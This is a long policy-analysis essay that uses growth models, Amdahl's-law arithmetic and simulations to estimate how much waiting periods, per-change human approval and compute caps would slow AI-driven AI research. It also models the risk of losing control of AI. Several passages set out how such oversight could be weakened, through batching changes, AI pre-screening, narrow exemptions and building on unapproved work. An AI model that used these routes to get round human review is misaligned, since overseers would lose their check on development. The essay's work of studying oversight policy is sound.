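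In Tadepalli's terms, a mandatory human approval is a research task that AI is never allowed to take over. Such tasks eventually limit the whole research process, but the limit can be very high. At Tadepalli's central value for how well tasks can substitute for each other, research output could still reach about 370 times what people would produce without AI, even if people permanently kept a tenth of all research tasks.

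Growth models of this loop are mostly forecasts about future AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether the loop can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. By their rough calculation, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for this to happen. Engineers' reports suggest that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, and that it has been rising. The loop therefore still seems to depend on growing hardware and staff.

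Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could start and then stall. Suppose training requires two processes and AI can improve only one. Once that process costs almost nothing, further improvements to it barely reduce the total cost. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors consider this and several other possible bottlenecks. They do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

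### Shortage of computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments. The main dispute is whether more or better researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, labour can replace computing power. If it is below 1, both are essential, so a fixed stock of chips limits how much research even unlimited labour can produce.

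Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how far OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted towards computing power between 2014 and 2024, as it became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. Their estimate was 2.58, which makes an explosion possible.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments close in size to the leading models, which became more expensive as those models grew. This time σ was about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improved that even a fixed human staff could produce one. They find this fairly implausible.

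They had only 27 observations and little information on how companies divided their computing power. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. If the true proportion changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which 90% of research and development computing power went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may define research differently, but the gap between them shows that this input is uncertain.

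Forethought had argued against the compute bottleneck a few months earlier, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economic estimates from other fields imply that unlimited research labour on fixed hardware would make software progress between 2 and 100 times faster. The estimate for US manufacturing implies a maximum of about 6 times. Forethought considers a maximum below 10 implausible for AI. The economic studies typically cover a doubling of workers relative to equipment, whereas automation could multiply AI researchers by many thousands and make each of them smarter. More efficient software also reduces the compute needed for experiments at a given capability.

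Forethought also answers the argument about experiments near the size of leading models. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against a value somewhat below 1, because a growing number of researchers could have made up for the loss. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the sceptics some support, since it found that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing power to discover and confirm.

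Forethought's preferred range corresponds to σ between about 0.83 and 1, so Whitfill and Wu's two results fall on either side of it. In this range, the bottleneck would hardly matter at first but could become severe once research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year despite the bottleneck.

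Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* raised a more practical doubt, that companies had too little computing power to give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of it. This prediction now looks wrong. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that AI used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though probably from a low base.

If computing power is the slowest step, an approval requirement is a small burden on a company but also a weak brake. Reviewers can read one proposal while earlier experiments are still waiting for chips, and a new model kept out of research would mostly have added labour that the company could not use. A cap on research compute would slow the company more, because computing power already sets the pace. If labour can substitute for computing power, keeping the best AI models out of research becomes a much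 stronger brake.

### Limits on running research in parallel

In the standard model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would need several rounds of designing, building and testing.

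Trammell identifies two limits on parallel AI research. Some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones, and adding chips does not remove that wait. Researchers must also avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Copies of one AI model share the same biases, so a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and exchange code and experiment logs directly, so replacing people with AI could greatly increase the number of researchers able to work together, though not without limit.

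The outcome depends on how fast tools for dividing and coordinating research improve. If they keep pace with the growing amount of research labour, the standard forecasts hold. If they improve more slowly than research labour grows but still faster than AI software, an explosion happens later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case is likely. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when additional agents stop helping.

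Because of these limits, the effect of an approval step depends heavily on where it falls in the development process. Suppose a thousand AI agents are testing separate ideas while the next training run waits for one decision about its data. Delaying 50 of the experiments might not affect the run at all, but delaying the decision by a week would delay the run by a week. A per-change rule could create a lot of work for reviewers while barely slowing the company, unless it also covered the few changes that everything else was waiting for.

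### Training time

Hiring more AI researchers does not shorten a training run that is already under way. As long as runs for leading models still take about three months, a short approval adds little delay. A ten-day review adds 11% to the total time for a 90-day run but doubles it for a ten-day run.

Companies may be able to shorten training runs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats training time and computing power as the two main obstacles to an explosion. It suggests that companies could use some of their efficiency gains to train each generation faster instead of making it more capable. Forethought later added training time to its forecasting model and reached the same broad conclusion, that three years of progress would probably happen in one.

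Chan and colleagues describe another way around the obstacle, in which a company repeatedly improves an existing model after its main training. They have no direct evidence of how far either approach can go. Many small upgrades might never trigger Amodei's waiting period, and repeated improvement would also make that loophole easier to use.

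## Growth models: what a wait or a limit on reviews does to the loop

In the standard equation, dA/dt = kA^r, an improvement speeds up research as soon as it exists, so there is no delay for a waiting period to lengthen. To study an approval requirement, a model has to include the generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to speed up research.

### What a minimum generation time rules out

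Ord replaces the continuous equation with separate trips round the loop. Trip n takes a time T_n and leaves AI capability at a level A_n. Capability reaches infinity at a finite date, which looks like a vertical asymptote on a graph, exactly when two conditions hold:

- The trip times add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many trips.
- Capability eventually passes every fixed level if the trips continue.

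If the times for successive trips around the loop add up to infinity, only a finite number of trips fit in before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the times add up to a finite total and capability has no upper limit, capability passes every level before that much time has passed.

A toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 meets both conditions. In the model, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, so each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the researchers. The first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

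Capability reaches infinity in finite time only if the time per trip around the loop shrinks quickly enough. In one of Ord's examples, trip times shrink as 1/n (a year, half a year, a third of a year), and capability never reaches infinity even though every trip multiplies it by 2^A. In another, they shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and capability does reach infinity even though trip n adds only 1/n.

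If all research stops for a 60-day wait on each trip around the loop, every trip takes more than 60 days. At most six trips then fit into a year, so the first condition fails. How much capability rises in that year still depends on the gain from each trip. The figures below start from a capability level of 1.

| Gain from each trip | Long-run growth | Level after six trips |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 1 | In a straight line | 7 |
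| Doubles the level | Exponential | 64 |
| Adds the square of the level | Faster than exponential | More than 10 trillion |

Some other limit would stop the growth in the last row early, but the wait would not.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could approach zero even without an approval rule, because some steps always take a certain amount of time. A rule therefore matters mainly because it can set a much higher minimum than technology would, rather than because it rules out an infinite rise. Suppose technology allowed a new generation every three days, and each generation raised capability by 10%. Capability would grow about 100,000-fold in a year. If a 60-day wait with no research followed each generation, it would grow about 1.7-fold.

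Ord finds it plausible that, without a rule, growth during an explosion would be faster than exponential while AI drove the generation time down towards machine speeds, then exponential at a much higher rate than before, and would finally level off. A wait would end the faster-than-exponential phase early and lower the growth rate in the exponential phase. Even a tenfold speed-up with no further acceleration would bring a decade of progress each year, which Ord considers dangerous enough. Ord also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. A regulator would need these figures to know whether a given wait was long or short.

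### The strength of the feedback

A longer trip slows the loop but does not change whether one improvement leads to a larger one. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two effects with a number that works like the reproduction number of an epidemic:

R_AI = χa/σ

The gain, a, measures how strongly better AI raises the productivity of later research. χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next system. σ, hardness, is the rate at which further progress gets more difficult (not the elasticity of substitution, which economists also write as σ). A small extra improvement leads to a larger one on the next trip around the loop if R_AI is above 1, and its effect fades if R_AI is below 1.

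The length of the delay, τ, does not appear in this formula. Cunningham and colleagues independently derived a closely related condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which also contains no delay. In these models, a waiting period cannot by itself turn an amplifying loop into a fading one, but it can limit how quickly the amplification happens. However fast research becomes, the effect of an extra improvement cannot grow faster than ln(R_AI)/τ.

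If R_AI is 2 and the delay is half a year, as in Burtsev's main scenarios, the effect of an extra improvement can double at most once every 183 days. A wait that adds 60 days to the loop raises this to 243 days and cuts the maximum rate by a quarter. If a company had already shortened its loop to 20 days, the same wait would lengthen it to 80 days and cut the maximum rate by three-quarters. But when research is slow, it sets the pace and the delay matters much less.

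Requiring approval for each change can lower χ, the share of the gain that reaches the next system, which a wait cannot do. Suppose the gain is 2.5 times the hardness and χ is 80%, so R_AI is 2. If AI then proposes far more improvements than people can read, and only 30% of the gain gets through, R_AI falls to 0.75 and the loop stops amplifying. Burtsev notes that human review can become such a limit as the volume of research grows. But χ can stay high even with many people involved if they evaluate the AI's work efficiently.

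A loop can bring superintelligence much sooner even if R_AI stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, such a loop shortens the time to superintelligence from 96 years to 74. Burtsev chose the inputs for illustration because existing data do not provide separate estimates of gain, transmission and hardness. In all the main scenarios, growing difficulty eventually ends any amplification. A wait would change when capability reached its limit, but not how high that limit was.

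### A 60-day wait, generation by generation

Suppose the first generation takes 120 days to build, and each new model does the same amount of work in half the time. Without required waits, six generations take about 236 days. If a 60-day wait follows each generation and all research stops during the wait, this adds 360 days, for a total of about 596.

| Generation | Days of work | Ready for research without a gate | Ready for research with a 60-day stop |
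|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | Day 120 | Day 180 |
| 2 | 60 | Day 180 | Day 300 |
| 3 | 30 | Day 210 | Day 390 |
| 4 | 15 | Day 225 | Day 465 |
| 5 | 7.5 | Day 232.5 | Day 532.5 |
| 6 | 3.75 | Day 236 | Day 596 |

The wait takes up a third of the time for the first generation and 94% of the time for the sixth. Without it, all later generations combined would fit into another four days.

However, Amodei's proposal and the nine-month rule from Lifland and colleagues let research continue with an older model. Suppose the older model's work counts in full towards the next generation. Model 1 finishes training on day 120 but cannot start research until day 180. During those 60 days the older model does half the work on model 2, and model 1 then does the other half in 30 days. Model 2 finishes training on day 210, compared with day 180 without a gate and day 240 if research had stopped during the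 wait.

If the company continues this way, model 6 finishes training on day 345 and can begin research on day 405. The six waits delay it by a total of 169 days instead of 360. On day 345, three models are in their waiting periods at the same time, and the newest is eight times as fast as the best model allowed to do research. The rule delays the use of each new model in research, but it does not limit how many new models the company can train in a year.

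When a new model is m times as fast at research as the old one, a wait of D days delays research by about D(1 − 1/m) days. A 60-day wait delays research by about 5 days if the new model is 10% faster, 30 days if it is twice as fast, and 54 days if it is ten times as fast.

Another of Ord's equations covers this case more generally:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T))

Ord also represents the length of the loop with an equation in which progress today depends on the level of capability T days ago. The same equation describes a company whose AI researchers are all at least T days old. If T is fixed, capability never reaches a vertical asymptote, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

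In the simplest model, capability grows at a rate proportional to its past level. If capability would have doubled every 90 days without a wait, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time to about 125 days. If it would have doubled every 10 days, the same wait lengthens the doubling time to about 34 days. The wait slows the faster loop by a much larger factor, but capability in that loop still more than triples every 60 days.

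Forethought modelled a similar delay in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which it calls a rough research note. Its central assumption is that, after full automation, software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If every generation also needs a new training run, the company must use a sixth doubling to shorten those runs, so acceleration takes only about 20% longer.

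Forethought's spreadsheet model gives a much larger effect. It begins at full automation, with progress already about ten times as fast as today. In a typical run, the explosion takes 5 months without retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Part of the slowdown occurs because retraining uses half the computing power. The rest depends on how short training runs have become when the explosion starts.

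Better software can shorten a training run but not a legal waiting period. The waiting period is therefore a stronger brake late in the explosion, when training runs would otherwise have become very short. But it uses no computing power, and other research can continue during the wait.

### Review as a serial step

Per-change approval adds a step that takes people about as long as it did before AI sped up the rest of the work. Amdahl's law gives the effect on the whole process:

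speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI-generated hardware designs, applies the law to a process in which writing the design takes 20% of the time. An AI that writes 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast one would make it only 1.25 times as fast. The overall gain can be much larger if AI also speeds up specification and checking.

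Suppose one cycle of the AI research loop takes 100 days, of which people spend 10 on review. If everything else becomes 100 times faster, the other 90 days shrink to 0.9 and the cycle takes 10.9 days. The loop then runs about 9.2 times as fast, and review takes up 92% of each cycle.

| Speed of everything except review | Length of one trip | Speed of the loop | Gain from halving review | Gain from removing review |
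|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 days | 1× | 5% | 11% |
| 10× | 19 days | 5.3× | 36% | 2.1 times as fast |
| 100× | 10.9 days | 9.2× | 85% | 12 times as fast |
| 1,000× | 10.1 days | 9.9× | 98% | 112 times as fast |

Halving the review time speeds up the loop by about 5% before automation, which a company would hardly notice, and by about 85% afterwards. Cutting one day from review allows about 0.04 extra trips around the loop per year before automation and more than three afterwards.

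As AI speeds up the other steps in the development cycle, review takes up a larger share of the total time, so the same small percentage cut in review time speeds up the whole cycle more. The pressure to loosen a review requirement that limits the pace of development therefore grows even if the rule, the reviewers and the company's attitude to risk stay the same.

Waiting periods create the same incentive. In the example where research stops during the wait, halving the 60-day wait speeds up the first trip around the loop by 20% and the sixth by 89%. If research continues on older models, the incentive is weaker but still grows as progress gets faster. Halving the wait then raises the growth rate by about 15% if capability would double every 90 days without a wait, and by about 42% if it would double every 10 days.

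The calculation covers only the benefit of loosening the rule. Mistakes may become more damaging as AI improves, and a company that cares about them could decide to keep the review, even though it would give up more speed each year by doing so.

Amdahl's law also assumes that a company cannot make progress with less review. If people still do a tenth of all research tasks, the law limits the gain in research capacity to tenfold. The ceiling at Tadepalli's central estimate is much higher, at about 370-fold, because that estimate allows tasks to partly substitute for each other. How much approval slows a company therefore depends partly on how easily it can shift to research that needs fewer approvals.

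### How companies could win back the time

Combining many changes into one is perhaps the easiest response to a daily limit on approvals. Suppose a team can approve 200 changes a day, and each makes AI software 0.01% more efficient. Efficiency then doubles about every 35 days, however many changes the AI could write. If the AI puts ten such improvements into each change and reviews take no longer, efficiency doubles about every 3.5 days. The AI could also rank its proposals so that reviewers spend their time on the most valuable ones. A daily limit holds back the loop only if larger changes take longer to review or the rule limits their size.

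Waiting periods can also encourage larger steps. If research stops during every wait, the company in the earlier example could skip every other generation and reach the sixth in three jumps, each to a model four times as fast, on day 495 instead of day 596. The public would then face fewer but larger jumps, which is one of the dangers Ord associates with recursive self-improvement. If research can continue on older models, skipping generations delays the date the sixth is ready for research from day 405 to day 465. Allowing research to continue weakens the brake but removes this reason to make larger jumps.

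Another response is to let AI screen the changes first. If an AI reviewer clears 90% of them and people read the rest, 10 days of human review might fall to one. A trip around the automated loop would take 1.9 days instead of 10.9. A rule that a person must clear every change forbids this, though an AI could still summarise each change and point out possible problems. Under a rule that allows AI clearance, the brake weakens as the screening improves and companies send fewer changes to people, even if nobody amends the rule.

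Companies can also press for a narrower definition of what needs approval. In Tadepalli's model, cutting the share of tasks reserved for people from a tenth to a hundredth raises the ceiling from 10-fold to 100-fold if tasks cannot substitute for each other, and from about 370-fold to about 137,000-fold at the central estimate of substitutability. A seemingly minor exemption could therefore remove most of the rule's long-run effect.

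The effect of an approval requirement depends heavily on which changes are exempt. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Ord expects the gains from this to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, so exempting scaffolds might allow a short burst of progress. Exempting changes to the training process would let a much larger part of the loop run without approval.

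A company can keep working while it waits for a review decision. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that overlapping the writing and checking of designs can shorten a project even if the total amount of work stays the same. A company might build ten further changes on top of one still under review, and discard them if the reviewer rejects it. When reviewers approve nearly everything, the company loses little work this way and the review causes hardly any delay. A strict gate forbids building on a change under review, because that change would already be feeding into further development. The company could then use the waiting time only for work that does not depend on the change.

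### Does the need for human judgement grow with the work?

All these responses assume that a company can reduce the human work without losing much. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In Liang's model, a task consists of many small decisions, and some share of them is new to the AI. People have to say what they want in those cases, check the results, correct mistakes and divide up the work. Each of these kinds of work grows in proportion to the task, so a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort. Better AI reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows in proportion to the task.

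If this is right, AI research would always need people, and human judgement would slow the loop even without an approval rule. But Liang acknowledges that the result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The model assumes that a constant share of decisions needs human input and that checking takes longer when there is more to check. Liang's simulations reproduce the proportional relationship because they use the same assumptions, so they aren't independent evidence for it.

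They do show how far human effort per decision can fall. It is 1.05 units when the AI can infer none of what the person wants and 0.06 when it can infer 99%, so the AI could take on a project more than 17 times as large with no extra human work. Human judgement will remain a brake only if the effort per decision stops falling at some point while the amount of research continues to grow.

Some of Liang's supporting evidence is also out of date. In a METR trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 than without them, though they believed they were faster. Liang accepts that the tools have improved substantially since then. Anthropic reports that its staff have had to correct or take over from Claude less and less over the past year. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, rose 50 percentage points in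 six months to 76% in May 2026. These figures suggest that the effort per decision has fallen a lot, but a larger project may still need proportionally more effort.

The proportional relationship is most likely to fail where a computer can check the result. If people can state a goal once and a program can score every attempt, Liang agrees that human effort need not grow. Parts of AI research already come close to this. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose a problem in AI safety (how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rules, and a group of Claude agents designed all the experiments. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible performance in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work.

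However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This fits Liang's argument that people often discover what they want only after seeing a result. Someone has to notice that the score left something out, then change the goal and start again. If such surprises become more common as projects grow, the amount of human work will grow too.

Liang considers learning during a task the most likely way for the claim to fail. If an AI learns from each answer it gets, it may need help with a shrinking share of later decisions. Under one version of this assumption, the effort people spend explaining what they want grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. As of March 2026, Liang knew of no system that learned this way.

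Research might also have a novelty bottleneck without people supplying the new ideas. Liang argues that each breakthrough depends on understanding the last, so extra copies of an AI researcher do not help. But an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could work through a person's year of such steps in less than four days.

An approval rule can keep people in the loop whether or not the research needs them. If the law requires a person to inspect a fixed share of every change, the human work grows with the number of changes. Hiring more reviewers helps only up to a point, because they have to coordinate. In Liang's model of a team, 100 times as much work takes 10 times as long, even with 10 times as many people. A rule that requires only a signature adds almost no review work.

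## Simulations: how many weeks or months a waiting period buys

How long a waiting period would delay a company depends on how much of its research AI already does, how fast that share is rising and what else slows the work. The main published estimates of what a waiting period would achieve come from the AI Futures Model, a simulation that combines the AI Futures Project's best guesses about all three.

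### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates a leading AI company over time. The capability of the company's best AI depends on the computing power it has used for training multiplied by the efficiency of its software, so better software has the same effect as more chips. Software efficiency rises with research effort, which combines computing power for experiments, human labour and AI labour. As in the standard growth model, each gain makes the next one harder to find.

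AI contributes code and what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing worthwhile experiments and judging their results. The model measures taste against the spread of skill among human researchers. *AI Takeoff* (Bodkin, 2026), which presents a variant of the model, reports that the original raises AI's taste by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. That gain would lift an average researcher into roughly the top one in 700. Better taste lets the company improve its software faster, which gives the next AI better taste still.

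The group forecasts when AI will reach several milestones, including these three:

- An Automated Coder exists when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. This milestone is full automation of AI research.
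- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task and could automate nearly all white-collar work.

Like Forethought, the group runs its model many times with inputs drawn from wide ranges and reports medians. Some inputs are opinions. For example, the group polled AI researchers to estimate how strongly software progress depends on computing power for experiments.

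The model represents a waiting period as a lag. Under a 60-day wait, the simulated company keeps all its staff, chips and experiments, but the AI systems doing its research are always the ones from 60 days earlier.

### The estimated delays

Lifland used the model to estimate the effects of Amodei's proposed wait, Anthropic's 14-day trial and its six-week delay to pretraining. Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest version of the model and measured the delay to superintelligence, a later milestone. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rough estimate for a research compute cap.

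| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60 to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5 to 5 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
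| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 15% research compute cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods cause so little delay because work continues on the last cleared model, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. At the 2025 pace of progress, a 60-day-old AI trails the newest by about half a standard deviation of research taste. At twice that pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic today, the gap is about one standard deviation. At ten times the 2025 pace, it is nearly five, wider than the gap between an average researcher and a one-in-a-million researcher. A fixed wait therefore sets a company back more as progress speeds up, as in the simpler growth models.

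The company can also keep running experiments during the wait. In the AI Futures Model, computing power for experiments is the main limit on research during the period of rapid progress, so having slightly weaker AI researchers does not slow the company much.

The total delay can still exceed a single wait because the wait recurs with each generation. The company builds each model with weaker AI help than it would otherwise have had, so the model arrives late and work on the next one starts late too. Full automation of AI research is delayed by roughly one waiting period. Superintelligence is delayed more, by 2.1 waiting periods under the 60-day rule and 2.6 under the 14-day rule, because by then the company has gone through more generations and depends more heavily on its AI.

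The simulated delay for Anthropic's trial is 37 days, less than half the 84 days Häggström calculated by assuming a complete stop during each of six waits.

Gould and Bostock's two results suggest that returns fall as the waiting period gets longer, but that each extra day of waiting still adds more than a day of delay over the range up to 60 days. The first 14 days add about 2.6 days of delay each. Going from 14 to 60 days adds 89 days of delay for 46 more days of waiting, or about 1.9 days for each extra day.

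A milestone in the model marks the date when an AI has the required ability. Under a 60-day rule, a company with its first Superhuman AI Researcher would have to wait another 60 days before that AI could start work on a successor. The handover of research to AI would therefore come later than the two months in the table suggest.

Postponing pretraining by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by less than three days, the smallest effect relative to its length of any delay simulated. Research continues in the meantime, so the postponed training run will start with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model estimates. One likely reason is that the model applies every new algorithm to all the computing power the company has ever spent on training, as if its old training runs had used the algorithm too, whereas a real company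 has to spend new computing power to benefit.

### Capping research compute instead

Larsen and Dean's cap would cause several times as much delay as Amodei's wait, which would only make the AI researchers slightly worse. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research. Capping that share at 15% would leave the research with less than a quarter of what it had. The company would have to run fewer experiments and fewer copies of its AI researchers, and train new models with less computing power.

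Because the AI Futures Model emphasises experiments, its results favour a cap over a waiting period. The difference would be smaller if AI researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments.

The cap and the lag also slow progress at different times. In August, Lifland and colleagues compared their nine-month rule with their minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which work like a cap. The nine-month rule allowed faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. They think slowing progress matters more at high levels, because moving too fast is more dangerous there and the AIs of that period could help with alignment.

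They also like some side effects of a lag. The public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research, which would give society more time to respond. A lag also has its largest effect if progress turns out to be very fast. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development could readily accept the rule, since they would expect it to hardly slow anything.

Even so, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate caps as about equal to lags and freezes, or slightly better, and say they may well change their minds. Setting politics aside, they would combine the two, using the cap to slow companies immediately and the lag or freeze for its long-term and structural benefits. If one were much easier to enact, they would push for that one. Their paper, *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, is a reply to Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who prefers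 blocking internal use of new models to moving computing power elsewhere.

Combining a cap with a lag makes sense if the AI Futures Model is roughly right, because the cap has a strong effect from the first day and the lag has a strong effect near the end. The combination is also a hedge in case the model is wrong about experiments, since a cap is weakest in the situation where a lag is strongest.

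A cap requires someone to decide which computing power counts. Larsen and Dean include any use that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes AI safer: experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training stronger models, and running AI inside the company for any of these purposes. They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. Serving customers can also feed back into research. In their example, about 2% of the company's computing power nominally serves customers but produces results that the company trains on. Lifland and colleagues would forbid companies to train on customer data or to buy AI-generated data from outside, which would otherwise be an easy way around the cap.

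Larsen and Dean expect that even a year's delay most likely wouldn't prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up a more durable arrangement. By that standard, a waiting period that gains two to five months gains far too little time, however it compares with a cap.

### What the figures depend on

Lifland's figures for the 60 to 90-day wait assume that it begins in January 2027, a month after he published them. A law could hardly take effect that quickly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that full automation of AI research will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. If they are right, a rule that starts in 2028 could slow only the progress that comes after full automation.

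Starting early has a disadvantage too. Lifland and colleagues noted in August that pacing begun before the Automated Coder milestone lengthens the run-up to it and adds less time to the rapid period afterwards. Whether that is a good trade depends on which period is more dangerous. Starting early might also use up some of the US lead over China before slowing down matters most, unless the company could use the extra months to protect its models from theft.

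In the simulations, the waiting period also applies to every small improvement, and the company always complies. Exemptions and evasion would make the real delay shorter than the table shows.

The length of the delay also depends on when the wait starts. In the simulation, it starts once the company has trained AI of a given capability, and the company can use that AI for research only when the wait ends. Wang points out that a law could instead start the wait at the first checkpoint, or at any checkpoint similar enough to the final model. If an early checkpoint counted, much of a 60-day wait could pass while the company was still training the model, and the rule might then delay the company by only a few days per generation.

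The forecasts behind the delay estimates have changed sharply. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group who expected the fastest progress, gave a 50% chance of full automation of AI research before 2029. By November, every forecaster in the group thought full automation was likely within 2027 and gave a 35–65% chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. The biggest reason was METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, which the group took to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

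In response, the group kept only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. In these, the median date for full automation of AI research was February 2027. Requiring the histories to also match a 1.2-times speed-up in May ruled out some of the most explosive ones, which made the dates later. Simpler extrapolations that leave out most of the model's components gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion.

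This miss matters for the delay estimates because they depend on the same part of the model, which is how much research speeds up as AI improves. If the group still underestimates that speedup, each wait would set a company back further, but the law would also have less time to come into force.

Bodkin's model separates two kinds of research taste. One is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold up in a large one, which researchers can check fairly easily. The other is judging whether a better test score means a better AI, which is much harder to check and therefore harder to train AI to do. If both improve at the AI Futures Model's rate of three standard deviations a year, the model forecasts a Top-Expert-Dominating AI in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation a year, the forecast moves to February 2029. This 20-month difference is at least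 four times the delay that Lifland expects from a 60- to 90-day wait.

Bodkin also models a rule requiring people to understand and answer for the results. This adds work for the simulation's human researchers, who divide their time between writing code, judging experiments and overseeing AI agents. The rule is closer to per-change approval than a lag is, because the delay comes from a shortage of human hours rather than a fixed number of days.

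Lifland's medians come from very wide distributions, so a precise figure such as 126 days can suggest false certainty. Agreement between the estimates adds little confidence because they share one set of assumptions, and a fault in those assumptions would affect all of them. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own model, Bodkin adapted it, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate through the project.

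### How much risk the extra time removes

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models how time relates to risk, since dates alone do not show how much safer a delay makes people. In the model, a single company divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator that wants more safety research can take the computing power for it from customers or from capabilities research, but only taking it from capabilities research also slows the development of more capable AI.

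The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its probability per month, given that it has not happened yet, is:

λ = (h(F) + k(F) dF/dt) e^(−S)

F is the capability of the company's AI, which rises from 0 at the Automated Coder milestone to 1 when AI dominates top experts. The term h(F) is the risk of using an AI of that capability for a month, and k(F) is the risk of each further step in capability, however fast the company takes it. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves all later risk. Delay reduces risk by giving S more time to grow before each new level of capability, but it also adds risk because the company spends more months exposed to h(F) at every level.

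Gan's main scenario makes these assumptions:

- At full speed, the period from F = 0 to F = 1 lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of losing control. An alternative scenario uses 25%.
- The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.
- Half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power. Doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
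- A complete 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% risk to 40%.
- Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.
- The danger ends when F reaches 1.

Under these assumptions, a regulator who takes the computing power for safety research entirely from customers, and concentrates that research early in the period, cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. In the alternative scenario, the risk falls from 25% to 14%. The best of the tested rules that also cut capabilities research does less than one percentage point better, so most of the available safety gain comes without any delay to AI capabilities.

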